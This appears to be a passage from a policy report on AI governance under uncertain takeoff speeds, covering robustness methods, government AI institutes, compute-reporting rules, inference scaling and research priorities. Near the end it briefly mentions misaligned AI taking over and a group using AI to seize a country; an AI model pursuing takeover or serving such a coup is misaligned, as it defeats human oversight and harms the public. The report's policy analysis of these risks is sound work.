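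A deeper objection, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that robustness may hide a probability judgement. Calling a strategy robust because it does well in most of the listed futures treats those futures as equally likely. An analyst who lists 80 futures with a fast takeoff and 20 with a slow one has in effect given a fast takeoff a probability of 0.8. Mogensen and Thorstad find the same assumption in earlier work that the method builds on. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of an early decision by the share of acceptable final outcomes that it left open, and noted that this was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability.

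Another ancestor, Starr's domain criterion from 1966, chooses the option that is best over the largest share of possible probabilities. In the example, F is best over about 56% of the range of *p*, S over 38% and R over only 7%. Starr's rule therefore picks F, although its purpose was to make decisions less sensitive to any one probability. R does well only if the team wants a good enough result rather than the best one. R meets a required expected payoff of 5 at every value of *p*, but it never meets a requirement of 5.5, which F meets over half the range. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method has no rule for setting the threshold.

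They think the objection about hidden probabilities may be answerable, and there are at least two partial answers. First, searching for failures does not involve counting futures, because a single plausible future in which a plan fails is worth knowing about. Second, Lempert and colleagues suggest leaving probabilities until the end and asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. The team choosing between the original three projects can then ask whether *p* is above 0.444. Members who estimate *p* at 60% and 90% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose F.

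Supporters of deep-uncertainty methods also argue that relying on best-estimate probabilities is risky. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters recommended giving future emissions scenarios a single set of these probabilities. Members of a society for the study of deep uncertainty replied, in *Climate change: making decisions in the face of deep uncertainty*, that this could give policymakers "a false sense of certainty" and lead to costly adjustments later.

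The objection still seems partly right, because deciding which futures are plausible enough to list is a judgement about probability. But the judgement is coarse, and people with quite different forecasts may be able to share it. The method helps least when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Team members who put *p* at 35% and 50% still disagree about whether to choose S or F, and R may be the only project both can accept.

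Robustness also doesn't suit everyone. Lempert and colleagues accept that people who find the status quo intolerable may care most about the few futures in which they could achieve a great deal. Jurkovic, who thinks that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause within a year, is in a similar position. An agenda that scores a steady 5 across scenarios has little appeal for someone who expects the fast scenario to decide everything.

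There is also very little evidence that these methods lead to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the policies they have informed will play out over decades, so nobody can yet observe the results. The failures of traditional forecasting don't show that these methods are better. Haasnoot and colleagues, citing earlier work on planning, add that even watching a plan over time shows little unless a competing plan runs alongside it. AI governance could produce such a comparison sooner than water management can. If a funder chose half its projects in 2027 by expected value and half by robustness, it might learn something by 2030.

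## Do expertise and institutional capacity keep their value in every scenario?

In the example of projects F, S and R, training civil servants to test AI systems was worth 5 units whether takeoff was fast or slow. Those payoffs were illustrative, but many governance researchers believe that real expertise also keeps its value in either case. They argue that whatever happens, governments will need people who understand AI and institutions that can act on their advice.

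### Research as a source of advisers

Dafoe set out an early version of this argument in a September 2020 essay. In his *asset-decision model*, research produces assets that somebody later uses to make an important decision. That person could be a head of state, a general, a diplomat, a chief executive or an AI researcher. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers, their credibility and their connections to people in power.

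Dafoe uses the term "product model" for the more common view that research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits a well-defined problem such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside those answers. He still advised researchers to concentrate on writing good papers, because that is how they gain expertise and a reputation.

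Dafoe illustrates the model with the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But nobody in 1913 could have planned for factors that decided the negotiations, such as disputes over Eastern Europe, Soviet espionage and the voting rules of the new United Nations. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical skill of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped the plan. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that useful experts had to know their subject, adapt it to the negotiation at hand and have the trust of people "in the room".

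The case supports only part of his argument. International control failed even though the US government could call on some of the world's best physicists. Groves had also helped convince officials that the American monopoly would last a long time. He could do so because he controlled the information about weapons and uranium supplies, and a government that relies on one expert cannot tell when that expert is wrong.

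The 80% figure is a guess by Dafoe, who was then running a research centre that trained people for the field. It also depends on timing, since he concedes in a footnote that written answers matter more as a problem becomes urgent, for example when somebody has to draft the constitution of a new institution.

Suppose a project on AI treaties is worth 10 units, 2 from its report and 8 from the people it trains. If the report was wrong about which countries would lead in AI, it may be worth nothing, but the people keep most of their skills, worth perhaps 6. The project's *residual value*, what it is still worth after its premise has failed, is then 6. But if AI research becomes fully automatic a year after the project starts, the trainees will still be junior and unknown to ministers. The value of having trained them might fall from 8 to 1, which would make the report the more valuable part.

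Expertise in general may stay valuable in every scenario, but the value of a particular post often depends on which one occurs. Dafoe thought that people who expect superintelligence soon, through rapid self-improvement, should concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. If AI instead changes society gradually, as electricity did, governments need specialists in fields such as competition law and international security. He recommended a broad mix.

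### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the state. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. It assumes, among other things, that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that building this ability takes years.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because they argue that governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to these preparations. They think even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition easily justifies the investment in a measure. The only downside that worries them is harm to innovation.

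This argument could justify too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precautionary spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Staff time is also limited, as well as money. An official who understands AI and has a security clearance can't design a testing programme and negotiate with allies at the same time, however large the budget.

Winter and Bullock propose many measures, mostly for the US. They do not sort these measures by takeoff speed, although speed greatly affects what each could do.

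| Measure | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety policies | The policies may describe models the company has already replaced | Outside researchers can compare companies and find gaps over many years |
| Companies report confidentially to a government agency, and auditors check them | Officials may see the jump coming, but only if reports arrive every few weeks | Regulators build up evidence on which to base later rules |
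| The law protects whistleblowers | Staff may be the only people who can warn officials in time | Still useful, though officials have other ways to find out |
| Companies, agencies and allies set up secure channels for sharing information | They can coordinate at once instead of building the channels during an emergency | Allies can develop common tests and standards |
| Rules are flexible, with some duties starting only when a model reaches a set capability | Duties can start without a new law | Agencies can update definitions as the technology changes |
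| Governments test models and support independent testers | Useful if testers see models while companies are still using them only internally | Testers can improve their methods with each generation of models |
| Governments set voluntary security standards to prevent theft of models and research secrets | Very valuable, since a thief could gain a large lead that nobody could take back | Valuable, but rivals have more time to catch up without stealing |
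| Governments hire more experts and keep a reserve of private-sector advisers | Only people already hired or on call can help | Governments can train specialists for each industry |
| Congress does not broadly override state AI laws | State laws already in force may be the only ones that apply | Congress can learn from what the states try |

Whistleblower protection is one inexpensive measure that matters most in a fast takeoff. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds protection for people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address them. An engineer on another team who saw a model improving at an alarming speed might not qualify, and the company might not have broken any law. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when nobody had broken the law. Winter and Bullock point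 out that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning.

Flexible definitions help more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning model. An agency could have changed the threshold faster than the legislature, but it might still have needed months. In a takeoff lasting weeks, only duties whose triggers were already written into the rules would take effect in time.

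The reserve of private-sector experts, by contrast, is easier to use in a slow takeoff, when a company can spare an engineer for half a year. In a fast takeoff, the people the government would call in are probably the same people the AI companies most need, and officials would have to decide whether to trust advice from a company's own staff during an emergency.

### Whether capacity would be ready in time

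RAND concedes that many preparations would not mature under the shortest timelines, and this applies to nearly everything in the table. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to do much of this work far faster, or events might overtake it entirely. RAND treats this as a reason to hurry, but hurrying helps only with steps that somebody can shorten. A ministry can raise salaries within a year, whereas Congress, which passed only 27 bills into law in 2023, may not act at all.

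A delay can remove the advantage of capacity in the earlier example. Suppose the trained civil servants have only a 50% chance of being ready in a fast takeoff. Project R's payoff there falls from 5 to 2.5, and its regret rises from 5 to 7.5. Project F, the emergency plan, takes only months to write and has a worst regret of 7, so F becomes the better choice under minimax regret. Project R is better under that rule only if the civil servants' chance of being ready is above 60%.

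Institutional capacity keeps more of its value if AI progress stalls. Winter and Bullock expect their measures to be mostly redundant in that case, but this seems too pessimistic about the staff, though perhaps not about the emergency arrangements. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* argues that existing systems can already reshape labour markets and institutions, so governments would have plenty of work for technical experts even without further breakthroughs. CFG also recommends faster policy processes and better forecasting. It bases these recommendations on ten stories about the future, but hasn't tested whether governments with these abilities would do better in them.

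### Two institutes founded in 2023

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Their later histories show how much an institute's capacity depends on the government that runs it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. It also says that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, which is the kind of trusted access Dafoe had in mind. Even so, the plans of DSIT, the science ministry that runs the institute, show its allocation falling from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and staying there until 2029/30. Then OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during testing, and in October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges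 more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. That equals two years of its planned budget. Britain already had a team that could use the money, whereas a country starting from nothing would first have had to recruit one.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with a narrower focus on national security and foreign AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP also puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the $10 million in CAISI's regular budget would pay for at most 28, with nothing left for compute.

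Hardly anyone in Washington opposed the centre openly. In January, FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Winter and Bullock note similar agreement about testing among AI companies and civil society. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. But the centre still hadn't received the money when models that were good at hacking were released. IFP says the government was largely unprepared for Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

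The centre then lost much of its independence and its leadership. In April a new director lost the job within days of starting. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). On 26 June, Senator Budd's office wrote to two White House officials about reports of an order to stop publishing test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre's regular budget was about one-eighth of the British institute's.

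The American centre may still be useful despite these events. It may brief officials privately, and some people quoted by ABC News expect closer ties with the White House to bring it more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. In Dafoe's terms, the centre may be gaining access to decision-makers while losing credibility with everyone else. State legislators, foreign governments and outside researchers cannot use results that the centre shares only in private.

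Two countries are too few to show what makes an institute last. Britain has fewer leading AI companies than the US, so its ministers may face less pressure from them. A well-funded institute also doesn't guarantee good decisions. AISI is a research organisation, so it can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to act on the warning.

### Too slow or too eager to regulate

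Some critics want strict rules now and think a strategy of preparation would delay them. They might favour licensing that allows companies to develop only systems already proven safe. Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology and that mistaken rules are hard to remove. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make the world safer, since authoritarian states would keep developing it. They add that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even critics who still want one should back capacity-building while they campaign for more.

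That works only if capacity and rules do not compete, and sometimes they could. Winter and Bullock would ideally replace the states' transparency laws with a single set of federal rules. They think one bill could realistically do both, though they stress that getting any AI law through Congress is hard. If such a bill passed, states could lose the power to require stricter disclosure.

Very short timelines are a bigger problem for Winter and Bullock's position. If Jurkovic is right that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause within 6 to 12 months, several years of preparation would use up the time in which governments could act. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they give no test result or date that should prompt governments to move from preparation to regulation. They also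 wrote six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who finds that assessment convincing could accept their reasoning and conclude that governments should regulate now.

Other critics think the plan would create a regulator before anyone has shown a need for one. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, wants governments to rely on existing law and voluntary standards. An agency full of AI experts with no emergency to handle might look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern, and they admit that reporting duties could become burdensome and that broad whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets. They reply that most of their measures give the government information and staff but little new power over companies. They also think an unprepared government is more likely to overreact when it suddenly discovers that AI matters for national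 security.

They rely on Congress and the White House to restrain an overeager agency. The American centre's experience makes this less reassuring, because political supervision can prevent overregulation but can't protect a testing body from politicians who don't want its results published.

Winter and Bullock are more cautious about powers that a government could abuse. They deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They admit it might need the same powers in a real crisis. Leaving them out does little harm in a slow takeoff, when Congress has time to pass a law, but in a fast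 one, well-informed officials might have no legal way to act on what they know. As a partial safeguard against abuse, Winter and Bullock suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

Private bodies could do some of the work. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed relying on private governance at least as much as on government rules, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of private regulators. Winter and Bullock support the general idea but point out that both proposals still need a competent government office to license and supervise the private regulators.

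Spreading expertise across several institutions also makes it harder for one government to waste it. Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research, and Sarma and colleagues recommend building capacity in universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships to check influential forecasts. METR published its assessment of Anthropic while the American centre was publishing nothing. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation and had to accept its redactions. A government agency with legal powers might have avoided both constraints. Training programmes could prepare people to work for either government agencies or independent testers, so that graduates can still use their skills if a government cuts its institute or a company stops cooperating with outside testers.

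## Is compute reporting worth having in every scenario?

Government testers need to know which companies are training advanced models, and early enough to test them. One way to find out is to require large developers to report how much compute they have and how they use it. Chips are physical and expensive, so officials can count them more easily than they can measure talent or ideas. For most of the LLM era, more training compute has also meant a more capable model.

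Winter and Bullock think reporting is obviously good policy. They estimate that under a rule the US government proposed in 2024, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Reporting is a *no-regret measure* if its benefits outweigh that small burden in every scenario considered, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them. It could still fail this test if officials learned nothing that would change a decision, or if a reassuring report led them to stop looking for a danger that compute figures don't show.

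### What companies can report

A developer can announce a large training run before starting it and give the expected compute and finishing date. It can also report how many chips of each type it controls and where they are. Officials can check this against chip sales and electricity use. Some developers rent their chips, so cloud providers would also have to name the customers who use the most computing power.

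A less familiar item is the share of compute that a company uses for AI research, including experiments and running AI agents that do research, instead of for serving customers. It is the hardest item to check because outsiders cannot easily see what the chips are doing and the line between research and other work is unclear.

The items are more useful when reported together. Suppose a company reports 100,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they average 40% of that speed, they do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The company says it used 0.5 × 10²⁶ to train a model for release and 1 × 10²⁶ to serve customers. Officials can then ask what it did with the other half. The explanation may be routine, but officials who saw only the training figure would not have known to ask.

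Winter and Bullock propose that companies send the sensitive details to a federal agency, because state governments generally lack the capacity to process such reports securely.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

The usual estimate of the compute used to train a standard language model is *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, running forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter.

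Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

*C* = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but well below the 10²⁶ that American rules have used. The EU's AI Act would therefore presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California's law would not count it as a frontier model.

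The formula can misestimate training compute for newer models. Many use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* should then count only those. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*), so using the larger number would overstate its training compute about 23-fold. The formula also leaves out later training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for its initial training, so 6*ND* would miss about half the total. A regulator therefore needs the company's own count and an explanation of how the company calculated it.

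### What governments learn under five sets of rules

| Rule | What a government learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, safety test results, protection of model weights, and the location and power of very large clusters | On an ongoing basis, including plans |
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models apply since August 2025) | That a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP or will do so | Within two weeks of the company meeting the threshold or knowing that it will |
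| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use, and critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Who the large developers are, who owns them, and critical safety incidents | Before a company develops or operates a frontier model in the state, then at least every two years; incidents within 72 hours |
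| US rule on remote access to chips (November 2026) | Which overseas data centres want to supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Before chips are exported or put to that use; within 90 days for existing services |

The executive order called for the most reporting. It covered companies that were training or intended to train a model above the threshold, and it set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster could finish a 10²⁶ run in about a month, so a report on new hardware could have arrived before the run began. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried a pilot survey and proposed quarterly reports covering the six months ahead. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back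 in office, and the bureau dropped the proposal. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock thought the administration was unlikely to replace it.

The European notice can also arrive before training ends, since companies plan large runs in advance. But Ord points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could use a much more capable model internally for months without European officials learning of it.

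California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including a duty to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The summaries do not have to say how much compute the company used. They are due every three months, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a company may propose another reasonable schedule. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators removed a requirement to publish these internal assessments and made the summaries confidential.

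New York asks for less information in advance but gives the regulator more discretion. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the disclosure statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership. But the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that receives it. That seems to let the office ask about compute without a new law.

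The remote-access rule is mainly meant to deny compute to Chinese companies, but officials also learn how compute is used. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that from 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that renting out computing power was not an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to an overseas data centre supplying "significant" compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters must also report certain shipments to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

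Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the threshold is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore applies to customers using far less computing power than the executive order's clusters. It also counts linked data centres together so that a customer cannot avoid it by spreading work across several sites. Washington learns almost nothing from the rule about what American companies do in the United States.

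None of these rules asks what share of compute a company spends on AI research.

### The same reports in four scenarios

If AI improved slowly while businesses adopted it widely, reports would show that the largest training runs had stopped growing and that more compute was being used to serve customers. Officials would have years to respond, so annual reports would be early enough. The figures could help a government decide against new rules, or raise a threshold that had started to cover ordinary firms. These benefits are modest, but they could exceed the cost of reporting if only a few companies had to do it. A fixed FLOP threshold would make it harder to keep that number small, because more harmless projects would cross it as chips got cheaper.

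Reporting is most useful if capability keeps rising steadily with training compute. Each new generation then needs a larger run, which companies plan months ahead. With six months' notice, a testing institute could assign staff, arrange security clearances and prepare harder tests. A government could also decide which developers most need help protecting their models from theft. Forecasters might also use the growth of compute as a signpost.

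In an intelligence explosion driven by better software on existing chips, capability could rise quickly even if a company bought no new hardware and started no record-breaking training run. Reports on hardware purchases and large training runs might therefore show no change. The figure most likely to change is the share of compute going to AI research, as the company moves chips from serving customers to running automated researchers.

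Officials would also need that figure quickly. Suppose takeoff lasts eight weeks, companies report every 13 weeks, and each report takes two weeks to prepare. A report will reach officials before takeoff ends only if a reporting date falls in the first six weeks, which has a 6 in 13 (46%) chance of happening. A duty to notify officials within days of a large change in the research share would work much better. Officials could then send in testers, ask the company to wait before using a new model for its own research, or warn allies. The change would still be ambiguous, since the company might have started a large batch of experiments that will fail. Officials would know where to look, but they would need something like METR's assessment of Anthropic to find out what was happening.

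Compute reports are least useful if somebody discovers a way to train models with much less compute. If a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train took only 10²⁴, about 760 H100s could train it in under six weeks, and a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover it. Total compute might also fall, which officials could mistake for a slowdown in AI progress. If a large developer made the discovery, officials might still notice it from broader reports on the developer's activities, but a small company or university would not have to report at all. Reporting could then do more harm than good if a government had neglected capability tests or whistleblowers because it relied on those reports.

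Reports of planned training runs therefore pass the no-regret test in the first two scenarios, provided the reporting threshold is adjusted as chips get cheaper, but they have little value in the other two. Reports on how a company divides its compute are useful in three of the four scenarios, if they arrive soon enough.

### Inference scaling

Thresholds also depend on training compute being a good guide to capability. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord warned that this might stop being true because developers had started to improve results through *inference scaling*, which means using more compute each time a model works on a task. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The model would be well below the EU's threshold but have the abilities of one far above it.

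Few users could afford this for everyday work, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need only a few answers. Thresholds are partly meant to identify models that could give such help.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on benchmark results during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Extra inference compute brought diminishing returns in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. A model trained with ten times less compute needed about 25 times more inference compute to reach the same score, though the token counts given for one science benchmark (1.6 million against 111,300) imply about 14 times. Ord's example implies about 21 times, so the two roughly agree on the ratio but disagree about whether extra inference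 can keep making up for less training compute at that ratio across a thousandfold gap.

So far the data support Ruiloba Portilla's view. Models usually stop improving before they get that far, and small models gain less on hard problems. When OpenAI released two models on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming. But newer models can generally use more tokens before they stop improving. By October 2025 Ord had become more cautious, writing that the most capable models would probably still use a lot of training compute and that regulators did not necessarily have to abandon thresholds.

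He suggested a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, though this would make the rules less clear. Regulators could also test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's AI Act already allows officials to classify a model by its capabilities, but California's law would need amending.

Developers can also use inference during training, which raises a different problem. A company lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers without thinking as long, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and within 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten world champion Lee Sedol. Nobody has shown that the process works as well for general language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, since the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given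 level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year. But public data cannot show whether companies are doing it.

The AI Act counts compute that developers use to generate training data, so a model trained on that data could still cross its threshold. But the company could keep every version before the last one private. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them.

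### Cheaper training and distillation

Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If algorithmic efficiency is now improving two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra inferred from METR's findings, the same drop will take about 8 to 13 months. An agency could keep lowering the threshold, but perhaps not quickly enough after a sudden drop in the compute needed.

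*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, further lowers the compute needed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula. Generating the text requires only the forward pass, so it adds 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The new model could be nearly as good as Llama 3.1 405B on some tasks.

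Lowering the threshold to catch such models would bring in many harmless ones. If one company makes both models, a report on all its compute will cover them. If a rival buys the outputs, the best evidence is in the first company's customer records, and compute reports will not help much.

### Costs, leaks and licences

Winter and Bullock's estimate of one email every few months leaves out the work needed to prepare the email. If each report takes 200 hours at $200 an hour, five companies reporting quarterly would spend $800,000 a year between them, which is still very little for companies of this size. Three technical officials to read the reports would cost about another $1 million, based on IFP's estimate of salaries and overheads. The companies did not object to the basic idea when the government consulted them on its 2024 proposal, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what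 they would report and how often.

Reporting on cloud customers takes more work than a short report by five developers, because every large provider has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. The remote-access rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chipmakers to make these checks. The checks may be worthwhile for enforcing export controls, but that is a separate argument from the one for the developers' report.

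Leaks are a more serious drawback. California provides a confidential channel for the internal-use summaries, as CalMatters describes, but confidentiality rules do not stop a determined spy. Someone who learned that a leading company had moved most of its chips to automated research might conclude that the approach was working and rush to copy it. The information would be most dangerous in the fast scenario, where it is also most useful to officials. Collecting only totals and shares, without research methods or model designs, would limit the damage from a leak.

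Critics also worry that a duty to report will turn into a duty to ask permission, as has already happened once. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for reporting. Less than 15 months later, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used the same threshold to decide which closed models' weights needed an export licence. The bureau never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

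New York's law falls between reporting and licensing. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than licensing if the office must accept every complete statement, but a later law could add conditions. MIRI's proposed treaty would go much further, requiring approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and banning those above 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38 times as much compute as the ban would allow.

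An easy route from reporting to licensing will appeal to someone who wants a halt, but it is a drawback for anyone relying on the no-regret argument, because strict licences could do a lot of harm if AI improves slowly. Legislators can reduce this risk by denying the agency any power to reject a complete report and by making the reporting duty expire unless they renew it. Some risk remains because they cannot bind a future legislature.

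### Reporting by company

Many of these problems come from attaching duties to individual models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier AI companies instead. Ord thinks the lack of transparency about internal models strengthens the case for this. A company-wide report can cover models that never reach the public, inference as well as training, and repeated distillation within the company. It also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one, which Winter and Bullock say has already caused confusion under the AI Act.

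Which companies the rules cover then matters more. California combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, which spares small firms but also exempts a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no sales from the heaviest duties. A better test would be the total compute that a company owns or rents. This would still miss a small team with a much more efficient method, and regulators would have to count affiliates together so that a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting itself up.

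A short, confidential report from each company with very large total compute therefore comes closest to a no-regret measure. It would state how much compute the company controls, how it divides that compute between customers, training and AI research, and which large runs it plans. Quarterly reports would normally be enough, but companies would also give notice within days of any large change in the share used for AI research. The agency could not refuse reports, and it would need staff who could interpret them. The measure is not truly no-regret because, if AI comes to need much less compute, the report may be worth nothing, and it will do harm if officials treat flat totals as evidence of safety.

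New York's office might be able to try part of this in 2027 by adding questions about compute to its disclosure statement. Companies normally renew the statement every two years, but they must also renew it when the information in it changes materially. If the office counted a large shift of compute into AI research as a material change, the company would have to file again. That filing would need to be due within days to give a useful warning.

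## Which research pays off under only one premise, and what does a wrong guess cost?

Governments can ask a company for a short report on its compute without agreeing on when AI will transform the world, because the report costs so little. Much governance research, however, depends on a premise about that timing. To judge such research, a team needs to know how likely the premise is, how valuable the work would be if the premise held, and what value it would still have or harm it might do if the premise failed.

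People debating timelines mostly argue about which premise is true, but the possible harm from a wrong guess can matter as much. Counting the harm of finishing late, for example, halved the expected value of the campaign for an international inspectorate.

### A bet on fast takeoff

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, so research would speed up enormously once the two were similar in size.

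Institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This is equivalent to the century lasting its normal length, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. In their view, misaligned AI will take over and nothing else will matter, while aligned AI can solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to AI. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough that AI can do most of the preparation for it.

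Other problems will arise before AI can help with them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. The superintelligence that came later would then belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup.

Some problems that arise late can also only be dealt with early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one is nearly 60 years old. New terms could determine whether the first country to build industry in space may keep everything it takes. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that much. Officials serving when an intelligence explosion begins would also have to rely largely on what they already knew.

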